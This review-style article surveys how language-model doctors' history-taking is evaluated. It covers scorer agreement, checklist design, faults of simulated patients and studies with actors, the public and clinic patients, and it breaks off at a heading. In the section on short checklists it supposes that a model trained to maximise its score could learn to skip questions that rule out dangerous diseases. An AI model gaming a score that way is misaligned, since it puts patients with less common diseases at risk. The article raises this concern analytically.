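A high average can hide very poor agreement on particular items. In the Tübingen study, kappa was between 0.15 and 0.49 for eight topics, although the overall figure was 0.83. Ambiguous or overlapping definitions explain most of these low values, but two were low partly because almost nobody asked about those topics. When nearly every mark is a "no", chance agreement is very high and a few differences are enough to lower kappa.

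Correlation is a weaker test than kappa because it measures only whether two scorers' marks rise and fall together. A judge that gave every interview ten points too many would still correlate perfectly with the experts. Yao and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge questions that GPT-4 had asked, and a model may judge its own style of questioning differently from that of others. GPT-3.5's scores had a correlation of −0.25 with the experts', so they tended, if anything, to fall as the experts' rose, whereas BERTScore, a program that only measures how similar two texts are in meaning, reached 0.86, probably because the task amounts to matching a question to a list.

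Human scorers also make mistakes. Nogales and colleagues at a university in Madrid had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check students' written records against a rubric that usually had 48 items, and compared its marks with the professors' marks. Three senior professors then reviewed the 536 disagreements and sided with Claude in 342 (64%). By that count, the original markers were wrong on 9.5% of all items and Claude on 5.4%.

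These percentages probably overstate Claude's performance, since the reviewers could read its written reasons and did not recheck items on which Claude and the first markers had agreed. Even so, the professors had clearly missed information in the records. Well over half of the disagreements concerned the history of the present illness, which covers the character, intensity and possible causes of the symptoms. All four decisive facts about the man with chest pain belong there, so scorers are likely to disagree most about the most important facts.

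MedDialogRubrics reports the weakest agreement with experts. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 acted as judges, and a criterion counted as met if at least two of the three judged it met. Their verdicts matched the experts' a little over 76% of the time, so they differed on almost three of the 12 criteria for an average patient. GPT-5 and Gemini were also among the doctor models, so they helped to judge their own interviews. The paper does not report how often the experts agreed with one another, so it is hard to say whether 76% is poor or close to the best possible.

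All these studies measure whether scorers agree that an interview covered an item, not whether clinicians agree that the item belonged on the list. A judge model can apply a bad list consistently. Three of the studies scored students, and doctor models speak more fluently and ask longer questions, so the same judges may agree with clinicians more or less often when they score a model.

### Remedies and their costs

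#### Scoring only the decisive facts

*Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) provides the most direct evidence for any remedy. Teachers at four Chicago medical schools wrote six standardized patient cases with checklists of about 20 items each. Four clinicians then picked out the items that distinguished between the competing diagnoses, and the researchers scored 155 final-year students on both the full and the shortened checklists.

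| Measure | Long checklist | Short checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the actors' marking (κ) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| How well an item separates strong from weak students | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Consistency among the items | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Generalizability to other cases | 0.504 | 0.533 |

The short lists did better on every measure. Items that students could work through without thinking had added noise to the scores. But generalizability, which indicates how well a score would predict performance on other cases, hardly improved. By the usual formula for lengthening a test, examiners would need about 21 cases to reach a generalizability of 0.8 with the short lists and about 24 with the long ones. The number of cases needed matters less for models, which can question hundreds of simulated patients in an afternoon.

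Short reference lists can leave out questions that rule out a dangerous disease, such as the one about breathlessness. A model trained to maximise its score on such a list could learn to skip these questions, which would put patients with less common diseases at risk. Clinicians can avoid this by adding the missing questions, but that makes the list longer and leads to new disagreements about which dangerous diseases it should cover.

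#### Weighting the items

Weighting keeps routine questions on the list but makes them count for less. MedDialogRubrics gives each criterion an importance score and uses these scores to calculate weighted coverage. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (2021) advises examiners to set the weights while designing a station and to match them to what assessors consider important.

However, weighting adds another opinion to the score. In the chest pain example, the focused interview scored higher when items were weighted by diagnostic value, but the broad one scored higher when they were weighted by danger. Examiners of students can use past results to see which items work. *Scoring Computerized Patient Simulations* describes a computer-based exam in which a committee listed essential and harmful actions and gave partial credit for timing and order. Statisticians then calibrated each case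 separately, using the answers of several hundred students. Few tests of models could do this, because they usually compare a few dozen models at most, many of them closely related.

#### Using several references

If several sets of facts justify a diagnosis, a test can accept any of them. With acceptable sets E₁, E₂ and so on, and Ê the facts that the model obtained, the score becomes

Coverage = the largest value of |Ê ∩ Eⱼ| / |Eⱼ| over all the sets Eⱼ

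If one acceptable set for the man with chest pain contained only leaning forward and the recent cold, the doctor who asked about those two things would score 1 instead of 0.2. The formula favours small sets, so a carelessly written one would let a model score full marks after two questions. Clinicians also have to write the sets, and they may miss an unusual but valid route.

A less strict version has several doctors question the same patient independently, then weights each fact by the share of doctors who asked about it. If all five doctors asked about posture, three asked about recent illness and one asked about work, the weights would be 1, 0.6 and 0.2. Nendaz, Gut and colleagues (2004), in *Degree of concurrency among experts in data collection and diagnostic hypothesis generation*, examined a related idea for student exams, basing the standard on what experts elicit when they solve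 a case alone. The scoring of script concordance tests, which examine how people interpret uncertain information, also allows for differences among experts. The main drawback of weighting facts this way is the time it takes, since every doctor has to complete the whole interview for every case. Common habits would also earn credit whether or not they were useful.

#### Asking a panel to edit the list

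MedDialogRubrics shows how much a panel can cover when language models draft the criteria. One model proposes criteria for a patient, drawing on clinical guidelines, another scores them, and the system discards or revises the weak ones. Three clinical experts then vote independently to keep or delete each remaining criterion and can suggest new wording. Criteria with at least two votes to keep them stay, and the team merges any that overlap.

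Even with this help, keeping 60,000 criteria took at least 120,000 votes in favour. Three votes on each would make 180,000, or 1,000 hours of expert time at 20 seconds a vote. The procedure as described has no step in which experts write their own lists before seeing the models' proposals, so they are likely to notice a bad question on the list more easily than a good one that is missing.

A panel's rule for reviewing disagreements needs a threshold that the scores can exceed. In GPBench, two general practitioners scored each response, and a third stepped in or the panel met if the two scores for any item differed by more than 10 points. No item in the history rubric is worth more than 10 points, so if the team applied that rule as written, no disagreement about a history could have triggered a review.

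#### Reporting the disagreement

Readers can use published agreement figures to judge how large a gap between two models has to be before it is meaningful. The useful figures are kappa for each item, agreement among the clinicians, and agreement between the judge and the clinicians on interviews conducted by models. Producing these figures requires at least two clinicians to score the same few hundred interviews independently.

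Test builders can also check how much the results depend on the list by merging or splitting facts, changing the weights or removing the unanswerable questions, then scoring the same transcripts again. This takes almost no extra work once the interviews exist. If merging smoking and driving into one fact reverses the order of two models, the difference between them comes from the list.

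## Studies of the simulated patient itself

Changing the simulated patient can change which of two doctor models scores higher, just as merging two facts on a reference list can. If the patient overshares, a model that asks poor questions still collects the information it needs. If the patient denies everything its record omits, a model that asks good questions collects false findings. Both faults affect the doctor model's score and look like differences in skill.

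Some arithmetic shows what oversharing does. Suppose a doctor model asks about a share q of the decisive facts, and the patient volunteers a share s of the others. The model then learns

Share learned = q + (1 − q) × s

If the simulated patient volunteers nothing, a model that asks about 90% of the facts learns 90% of them, and one that asks about 50% learns 50%. If the patient volunteers half of the remaining facts, the models learn 95% and 75%, which halves the gap. The first model stays ahead as long as the patient volunteers the same share of the remaining facts to both, but a vague question gives a talkative patient more room to volunteer facts than a precise one does. If the patient volunteers 30% of the remaining facts to the first model because its questions are precise, and 90% to the second because its questions are vague, they learn 93% and 95%, so the second model learns more.

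### Checking answers against the case

Most audits compare the patient's answers with its record. In CRAFT-MD, the paired experiment by Johri and colleagues, 99.995% of the simulated patient's answers to questions that the case covered were accurate, and 94.25% were complete. If omissions are independent, an interview with ten such questions has a 45% chance of at least one omission. The man with chest pain might say that lying flat makes the pain worse but not mention leaning forward, and the doctor model would have no reason to ask again.

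CRAFT-MD's patient was unreliable when questions went beyond the case, as students' questions often did in the Tübingen study. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) gives an example from 16 interviews with simulated psychiatric patients. One patient, whose profile had no information on past therapy, described having had psychotherapy in one session and denied it in two others, so different interviewers heard different histories from the same patient.

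Zhan and colleagues keep the simulated patient from inventing answers by giving it a fixed reply, which means that the information is "absent or negative". The doctor model can't tell which, so it may still mistake a gap in the record for a denied symptom.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had physicians audit whole conversations from *GPAgentBench-2K*, a test that uses 2,428 records of visits to general practitioners. GPT-4o mini plays the patient, and the doctor model can ask questions, examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer. Two senior physicians read 32 conversations, two from each of 16 doctor models, alongside the original records. They judged 96.9% of the patient's turns consistent with the record and 93.8% plausible for a real patient. They also judged that the patient had kept to its assigned personality and abilities in 87.5% of the conversations. The physicians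 agreed closely, with kappas between 0.81 and 0.98.

The first figure is somewhat inflated, because the physicians had to mark greetings and small talk as consistent. The audit also had no question about oversharing, so a simulated patient that recited the whole record in its first reply would have scored perfectly on consistency, although the physicians might have marked its speech as implausible.

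A stricter approach is to check each of the simulated patient's replies before the doctor model sees it. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model call to split a reply into separate medical claims. A program then looks up related terms in a large medical vocabulary, and another call compares each claim with the patient's record. "My chest feels heavy" passes if the record lists chest pain, but "I take my diabetes pill" fails if the patient has no diabetes. A failed reply goes back for rewriting. The rate of invented symptoms was 24.2% with no check, 17.8% with a check that relied on a prompt alone, and 6.7% with the full check. Ratings of realism fell slightly, from 4.18 to 4.05 out of 5.

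### Accurate patients who say too much

A simulated patient can keep to its record and still volunteer too much. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra play two versions of each of 30 psychiatric patients. For one version, the model received the raw case record and an instruction to play the patient. For the other, it received a profile that labelled each fact with a disclosure level. The patient could volunteer some facts and mention others once their topic came up, but it was to reveal a third group only when asked directly and hold back sensitive facts at first. Two psychology experts interviewed the patients without knowing which version they had.

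| What the experts recorded | Raw record | Profile with disclosure levels |
|---|---|---|
| Patient disclosed too much | 11 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Patient spoke artificially | 12 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Patient stated unsupported facts | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Expert's first diagnosis matched the record | 24 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Average authenticity, out of 5 | 3.47 | 4.50 |

Only two of the raw-record patients said anything unsupported, so at least nine of the 11 that overshared would have passed a check for invented facts. An accuracy audit like CRAFT-MD's can't detect oversharing.

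The diagnoses are harder to explain, because the experts did better with the more reserved patients even though oversharing should make a patient easier to diagnose. But the profiles also differed from the raw records in other ways. The model that wrote them knew the diagnosis and could add details of how the illness affected the patient's life, which may have made the disease easier to recognise. The experiment therefore shows that the profiles as a whole reduced oversharing, but not how much the disclosure levels contributed.

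Schlager, Jungmann and colleagues (2026) also tackled oversharing, in *Patients with Personality*. Mohta, Sethi and colleagues (2026) report in *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* that each of these patients has a personality defined on six dimensions and a hidden state that controls how cooperative the patient is and which facts it discloses. Repeated and targeted questions gradually bring out more of the medical facts. Mohta and colleagues object that these patients' openness doesn't depend on how the doctor behaves. In their own simulator, the patient's trust rises when the clinician is considerate and falls when the clinician is dismissive. The model that writes the replies receives a hidden fact only once trust reaches a set level and a further condition is met.

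These rules test different skills. A blunt doctor model that kept asking precise questions would do well with the first kind of patient but might never learn the decisive fact from the second. Real patients probably respond to both persistence and manner, but neither team's rule shows how much each matters.

In *Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared models with human standardized patients. They took 58 cases from two training books that print doctors' questions with the standardized patients' replies, and had each model answer the same questions in the same order. GPT-4o scored the replies on eight criteria, and physicians checked 86 samples. One criterion was controlled disclosure, which means giving only the information requested. On this criterion, the human replies scored 98.5 out of 100, the team's own system 98.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro 96.0, GPT-4o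 88.9 and the small model Qwen3-8B 84.3. The team's system first classifies the doctor's question and then retrieves only the matching fact, much like the state-aware simulator of Liao and colleagues.

The human scores probably overstate live performance, because editors presumably tidied the dialogues before printing them, and live actors make factual errors, as the actors in Nolan and Burke's study did. But the gap between Gemini and Qwen3-8B doesn't depend on the human replies, and it suggests that the choice of patient model strongly affects how much a doctor model learns without asking.

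### Simulated patients speak too neatly

In *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the records of 150 patients at a Chinese hospital's gastroenterology clinic, including word-for-word transcripts of their consultations. They gave language models the doctors' questions and compared the models' replies with the patients'. Most models, large and small, sounded too formal. Their replies were polite, well organised and medically coherent, with little emotion and few personal habits of speech. On ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.23. Two people who gave the same answer in different words would also score low, so these figures are hard to interpret without a human comparison.

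The comparison with real patients is also weaker than it looks, because a model drafted replies in about three quarters of the cases. To balance the types of patient, the team used Qwen2.5-72B to expand the 150 cases to 591, and people then checked the additions. Qwen2.5-72B also came closest to the reference replies on most measures. The difference between models and real patients is therefore probably larger than the averages indicate. The observation about formality is more convincing than the scores, because the models sounded too neat even compared with these partly model-written references.

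*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result by comparing models with actors. It used 21 transcripts in which clinicians had questioned people playing patients with respiratory illnesses, and ten models answered the same 1,095 questions. The people used 12.9 words per turn on average. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were close to that, at 11.8 and 13.2, but Claude Haiku 4.5 used 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 41.3 and Mixtral, an older open model, 89.7. All ten models used fewer interjections, such as "um" and "well", than the people. The models' replies were also closer in meaning to the question just asked, which suggests that people drift from the question more often.

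Word counts matter to a test because a longer reply can include more facts. The man can say in thirteen words that his pain is sharp and gets worse when he lies down, and he can give his whole history in ninety. The study did not count the facts in each reply, so some of the extra words may be padding.

Clear, orderly speech also makes a doctor model's task easier, as MedRoundsQA showed with patients of different education levels. If most simulated patients speak like educated people at their most articulate, scores will overstate how well models do with other patients.

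Ratings of realism can miss differences between simulated and real patients. *The Average Patient* (2026), a study of simulated psychiatric patients, points out that existing benchmarks measure whether a transcript seems plausible to a rater and don't compare the simulated answers with those of real respondents to the same questions. Each simulated patient could seem plausible even if the group varied far less than patients in a clinic do.

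### Harder patients

#### Patients who forget, ramble or misunderstand

VeriSim makes its patients harder to interview while trying to keep their facts unchanged. Mansouri and colleagues defined six barriers to communication: poor memory, limited health literacy, strong emotion, a rambling style, social pressures such as stigma, and fixed beliefs, such as those formed by reading about symptoms online. Each barrier has five levels of severity. With poor memory, the man with chest pain might say that it started "maybe last week" when it started yesterday. With limited health literacy, he might call it a bad stomach.

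The researchers tested seven open models on 300 cases from a synthetic data set and from emergency department records. Each model questioned a cooperative version of the patient and a version with two barriers that ranged from mild to fairly severe.

| Doctor model | Correct, cooperative patient | Correct, difficult patient | Drop in points | Increase in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | 15.3 | 34.5% |
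| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1% | 65.5% | 16.6 | 35.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 79.2% | 63.1% | 16.1 | 36.0% |
| Meditron-70B | 78.4% | 62.8% | 15.6 | 35.2% |
| BioMistral-7B | 64.2% | 41.8% | 22.4 | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | 21.6 | 48.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | 24.5 | 55.1% |

Every model lost accuracy even though its conversations were longer. The seven models ranked in the same order with both kinds of patient, but the gap between the best and the worst grew from 26.5 to 35.7 points. Testing with a cooperative patient had understated the smaller models' weakness. Training on medical text did little to prevent the loss, since BioMistral lost nearly as much accuracy as Mistral, the general model it is based on. All seven models date from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes of the drops may not apply to current systems.

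The researchers also sorted the failed diagnoses by cause. In 43.6% of them, an irrelevant remark by the patient led the model to the wrong disease. For example, a pneumonia patient's mention of a family trip might have led it to suspect a tropical infection. In 38.2%, the model did not clarify a vague expression such as "sugar problems". In the remaining 18.2%, it made a diagnosis too soon. A good interviewer could have avoided many of these failures, but some patients also withheld facts or gave a confused account of when their symptoms began. Doctors would also be less accurate with these patients, and the experiment doesn't show by how much.

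#### Patients who hide what worries them

*MedConceal* (Han, Chan and colleagues, April 2026) is a test in which the simulated patients have concerns they don't volunteer. Its 300 cases come from r/AskDocs, the online forum that also supplied ALFA's training questions. The hidden concerns are mistaken beliefs, fears, difficulties in communication, and worries about money. The man with chest pain, for example, might play down his symptoms because he is afraid that a heart problem would make him lose his driving job.

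A separate program decides when the patient reveals a concern. After each turn, a language model scores the clinician's words on ten features, including whether they respond to emotion and leave the patient room to talk. A formula turns these scores into a probability p that the turn would bring out a given concern. The program adds it to a running total of evidence E:

E(new) = α × E(old) + (1 − α) × p

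The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much earlier turns count. The patient reveals the concern once E passes a high threshold, or stays above a lower one for several turns. If α and the high threshold are both 0.6 (invented values), four turns with p = 0.7 raise E to 0.28, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.61, so the patient reveals the concern on the fourth. A single perfect question, with p = 1, would raise E only to 0.4. The rule rewards sustained good interviewing but also favours long conversations.

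Han and colleagues recruited 159 clinicians online and had them question the same simulated patients that five doctor models questioned. The clinicians averaged 8.2 turns, so each model had one run of 8 turns, plus another of up to 20. The table shows the share of the patients' hidden concerns that the questioning revealed.

| Interviewer | About 8 turns | Up to 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 56% | Not tested |
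| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 52% | 94% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43% | 93% |
| Doctor-R1 | 35% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 25% |

The clinicians did best when conversations were equally long. With more turns, Claude fell from first to fourth among the models because the small models kept drawing out concerns and it mostly did not. A test's turn limit can therefore change the models' ranking even when the patient stays the same. GPT-5.2 often correctly named concerns that the patient had never revealed. It had probably guessed them from the visible case, which is useful in a clinic but not evidence of good questioning.

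In a second task, the interviewer had to bring out the patient's main concern, address it and move the patient toward a recommended plan. Clinicians succeeded in 42.7% of cases, and the best model at 8 turns, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded in 29.3%. Doctor-R1, a model trained for medical questioning, matched the clinicians' success rate with 20 turns, but succeeded with different patients. In the 65 cases where only the clinician succeeded, Doctor-R1 spent 89.4% of its turns reassuring the patient or explaining a plan and 0.8% asking about concerns.

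The main results include no comparison with a patient who speaks openly, so they don't show how much the hiding lowers accuracy. Han and colleagues also reconstructed the concerns from forum posts, without confirmation from the people who wrote them.

#### Patients with difficult personalities

The patients in GPAgentBench-2K vary in personality, command of English, memory and level of confusion. Chen and colleagues took this scheme from *PatientSim* (2025). A patient may be impatient, distrustful, overanxious or long-winded, or may play down symptoms to please the doctor. The main scores pool all the patients, so they don't show which personalities lower scores the most.

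The nearest figure comes from an experiment in which the doctor model's diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of 4.1 points when it had to question the patient instead of reading the history. That drop includes the effects of having to ask and of the patient's personality. It is far smaller than the drops in VeriSim, probably because the model had the examination findings and test results from the start. The opening complaint also contained, on average, 2.2 of the patient's 4.9 symptoms, leaving fewer to ask about.

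### Whether the ranking survives a different patient model

A fixed simulated patient gives an advantage to doctor models whose questions suit the way it answers. If the doctor and patient models come from the same company, they may also use similar phrasing and interpret each other's messages unusually well. The table shows who played each part in five tests.

| Test | Patient | Doctor models from the same company | How the diagnosis was scored |
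|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 |
| Shin and colleagues | GPT 5.6 Terra | GPT 5.4 | Comparison with the profile |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Terra | Comparison of diagnosis codes |
| Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-70B and 8B | Medical codes, with a judge model for unclear cases |
| Li and colleagues (MEDIQ) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Multiple choice |

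In GPAgentBench-2K, OpenAI models play the patient, judge the diagnosis and are also tested as doctors. Chen and colleagues checked whether this overlap affected the judging by having Claude Opus 4.7 rescore the three strongest doctor models. No score changed by more than 0.7 points, and the ranking stayed the same. The paper does not report a similar check with a different patient model.

Other teams have replaced the patient model, but usually not to test whether this changes how doctor models rank. Mansouri and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-72B instead of Llama to play and check the patient. The rate of invented symptoms rose only from 6.7% to 7.1%, which is good evidence that the checking method doesn't depend on one model. They report how the change affected the quality of the patient, but not the accuracy of the seven doctor models. Schmidgall and colleagues tried three patient models in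 AgentClinic, but with GPT-4 as the only doctor, so they couldn't test for a change in ranking.

Han and colleagues replaced the model that scores each turn and so helps determine when the patient reveals a concern. The doctor models kept the same order in both tasks. DIPSY went further by changing the patient model itself, and its five doctor models kept their order on three measures. The results are encouraging, but DIPSY's rules gave both patients little freedom to overshare. Rankings are most likely to change when the patient model reads the whole record and chooses what to mention, as in AgentClinic.

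No one appears to have compared the diagnostic accuracy of several doctor models across several simulated patients of that kind. A simple experiment could use VeriSim's 300 cases and seven doctor models with three patient models from different companies, which would require 6,300 conversations instead of 2,100. If the three rankings of doctor models agreed, test builders could keep using one patient model. If they didn't, one doctor model's lead over another would mean little unless the patient model was named.

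## Studies with actors, members of the public and clinic patients

Researchers can avoid the faults of a simulated patient by having a person answer the model's questions. They have used trained actors, members of the public who read a written scenario, and patients who were about to see a doctor. An actor works from a script, so the researchers know the right diagnosis and every fact the model could have learned. They have no such script for a clinic patient. Studies closer to practice have more realistic conversations, but their scoring is less certain.

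### Constructed cases and trained actors

*Comparative Performance of agentic AI and Physicians in Taking Clinical History*, by Steinbuch, de Vos-Hillebrand and colleagues, reports a test similar to those described so far. Their system checks the history under standard headings after each answer and keeps asking questions until it has enough detail. Running on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or Grok-3, it questioned simulated patients based on 52 published case reports and 20 constructed scenarios. Three blinded physicians judged that it captured the relevant parts of the history with accuracy and F1 above 85%.

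The 85% is far above the best coverage in MAQuE, but MAQuE's long fact lists and turn limit probably explain much of the gap. The physicians involved in producing the 85% were judges, so it doesn't show how much a physician would have learned from the same patients, although the paper's title implies a comparison with physicians.

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a language model that Google trained for diagnostic conversation, partly on dialogues in which it played both the doctor and the patient. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians by having both question the same human actors. It is the journal version of the 2024 AMIE paper.

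The study used 159 scenarios from Canada, India and the United Kingdom, each with a correct diagnosis and a set of acceptable alternatives. For each scenario, the same actor had two text chats of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order. Nobody told the actor which was which. AMIE and the physician each listed three to ten possible diagnoses after the chats. Three specialists rated both conversations and both lists without knowing who had produced them.

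AMIE's list included the correct diagnosis more often than the physicians' list at every length from one to ten. The article shows the accuracies only as curves, but the gap was statistically significant at every length, with P = 0.0017 for the first diagnosis. The physicians listed 5.4 diagnoses on average and AMIE usually listed more, which favours AMIE when long lists are compared but not when only the first three diagnoses are.

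The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 scales, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. The two specialist scales with no significant difference were whether advice to escalate was appropriate and whether the answers were free of invented facts. AMIE therefore led on every specialist rating of its history taking.

#### Asking or interpreting

Tu and colleagues then tested whether AMIE's advantage came from gathering information or from interpreting it. They had AMIE make diagnoses from transcripts of the physicians' conversations, and a model graded the diagnoses.

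| Who questioned the actor | Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE | AMIE | High |
| Physician | AMIE | About the same |
| Physician | Physician | Significantly lower |
| AMIE | Physician | Not tested |

The physicians obtained about as much useful information as AMIE but drew less accurate conclusions from it. The researchers also cut the conversations short at various points and had AMIE diagnose from what remained. AMIE produced an accurate list of possible diagnoses within the first ten turns, at about the same speed from the physicians' conversations as from its own. The researchers did not have physicians diagnose from AMIE's conversations, so the study does not show whether AMIE's interviews are as useful to a doctor as they are to AMIE.

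The specialists thought AMIE took better histories, yet those histories were no more useful for diagnosis. Tu and colleagues note that AMIE's replies were longer and more structured, which may have looked like greater care. If so, ratings of history-taking partly measure presentation and can't replace checking what information the questions brought out.

The text chat probably held the physicians back. They had two practice sessions, but doctors more often consult by phone, by video or in person, and in the chat they could neither hear nor see the patient. AMIE therefore gathered information as well as physicians working in an unfamiliar medium, which is a lower standard than physicians at their best.

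The actors may also have made the task easier, because they were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, who know which details matter and how to describe them. Models in MedRoundsQA did better with simulated patients who had medical training, and AMIE did worse with simulated patients who had poor English.

The scenarios also differed from ordinary primary care. Only ten described a person with no new worrying illness, whereas primary care doctors spend much of their time ruling disease out. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* is a little closer to practice, because actors chatted with AMIE or a physician three times, about two days apart. This tests whether the treatment plan changes as new facts arrive more than it tests how well the first history is taken.

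### Members of the public with a written scenario

Unlike an actor in an OSCE, who answers a doctor's questions, a person who opens a chatbot at home has to decide what to type. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on this situation, run at the University of Oxford. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios about an illness at home. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice.

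Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or the National Health Service's website. Each group completed 600 scenarios. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers therefore controlled the facts and the correct answers, as in a test with simulated patients. Unlike real patients, though, participants read about symptoms they didn't have.

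When given the scenario text directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

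#### Where the answer was lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to split the loss into two steps.

| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full scenario | Named one while chatting with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models lost about 26 points because they were talking to a person instead of reading the scenario. At least another 34 points were lost between the chatbot's suggestion and the participant's final answer. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, so a participant who copied down everything the chatbot suggested would have been right about twice as often.

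The researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what people had left out. In 16, the first message contained only part of the information needed. Participants added symptoms later in seven of those, sometimes because the chatbot asked, but not in the other nine. Someone playing the man with chest pain might type "I've had chest pain since yesterday, could it be stress?" and leave out the effect of posture and the cold. Several participants asked narrow questions like this, which limited how useful the chatbot's reply could be.

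The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, it based its answer on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia".

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) takes the Oxford result as evidence that tests ignore the stage before a medical problem has a clear form. It calls this missing stage the "preformulation gap" and argues that benchmarks should test it separately. The 26-point loss supports that argument. But participants lost more after the chatbot had named a relevant condition, and no question about symptoms could have prevented that directly. Better questions might still have helped by shortening the list of conditions participants had to choose from. The chatbots suggested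 an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant.

The three models date from 2024, and the chatbots had no special instructions to take a history. A current model that asks more questions might recover much of the first loss, but the experiment can't show how much of the second it would recover.

#### Simulated users did not predict people

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. Each simulated user received a scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions, for 300 conversations in total. The simulated users did much better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right action in 57.3%.

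A test that overstates every score can still be useful if it shows which cases are difficult. To check this, the researchers fitted a line predicting people's accuracy on each scenario from the simulated users' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that scenarios ten points apart for the simulated users were, on average, also ten points apart for people. For the course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For the conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, which amounts to no relationship. The simulated users were also unnaturally uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated users got the course of action right or all ten got it wrong.

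The failure shows that good results with simulated users are weak evidence that a chatbot will help the public. It doesn't show that simulated patients answer a doctor model's questions badly, because these simulated users had a harder job than the simulated patients in most interactive tests. They had to start the conversation and choose an answer at the end.

### Patients at a Boston clinic

In 2025, AMIE took histories from patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited adults who had booked an urgent appointment about a single complaint. Each patient chatted by text with AMIE up to five days before the visit, while a physician watched by screen sharing. AMIE then gave the patient some possible diagnoses to discuss with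 the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. This version of AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

One hundred patients completed the chat, and 98 of them kept their appointment. The supervising physicians had four criteria for stopping a chat, including a risk of harm and severe distress, but never had to use them. They spoke up three times, for example to correct AMIE when it placed a past operation in the future. With only 100 chats, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The patients knew that a physician was watching, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, so the man with chest pain might never have reached AMIE. The study didn't test whether AMIE would have sent him to hospital.

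Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had put that diagnosis first in 55 of the 98 cases (56%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 66%), among its first three in 73 (75%) and among its first seven in 88 (90%). In eight of those 88, it had named a very close diagnosis rather than the exact disease. The 90% figure is based on lists of up to seven candidates, more than a doctor can usually pursue in one visit.

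The study had no control group, so these figures don't show how much AMIE's questions contributed. Someone who knew only the opening complaint might have listed the right diagnosis in many of the cases. The researchers' analysis of AMIE's working list after each turn suggests this, because the list was often accurate very early. Further questions improved the list in conversations where AMIE's first diagnosis was right, but in the others it was about as good at the end as at the start. AMIE's stated confidence rose in both kinds of conversation, so it didn't help identify which diagnoses were wrong.

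Brodeur and colleagues also had internists compare AMIE's list with the doctor's, without telling them which was which. The internists rated the two lists equal in 67 cases, the doctor's better in 18 and AMIE's better in 13. These ratings do not compare AMIE's questioning with independent questioning by the doctors, because the doctors could examine the patient, consult the medical record and read AMIE's transcript. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, however, the doctors said they had not had time to read the transcript.

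The internists rated the history-taking very highly. AMIE got the top mark for exploring the main complaint in 97 conversations, for past illness in 83 and for medicines in 81. It got the top mark for family history in only 43, but the raters judged that leaving it out was acceptable in another 43. AMIE would have lost points for those acceptable omissions under a fixed checklist. Clinicians can avoid that problem by deciding which topics a patient's complaint calls for, but they can judge only the conversation that took place, so they would miss an important symptom that nobody mentioned.

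### Vertigo clinics in China

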